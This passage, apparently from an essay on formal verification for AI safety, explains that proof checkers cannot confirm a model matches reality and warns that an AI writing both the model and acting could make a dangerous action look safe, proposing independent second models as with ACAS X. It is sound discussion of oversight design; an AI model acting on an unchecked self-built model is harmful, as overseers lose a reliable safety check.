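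Defenders also expect AI to do much of the work of building models and proofs. This would make detailed models far cheaper to build, and a small, trusted program can check a long proof regardless of which system wrote it. But no program can verify in the same way that a model matches reality. If one AI system both writes the model and acts in the world, the same misunderstanding could make a dangerous action look attractive to the system and appear safe in the model. Engineers could reduce this danger by having separate teams or systems build a second model from different data, as the Lincoln Laboratory engineers did when they evaluated ACAS X on encounters drawn from radar records.
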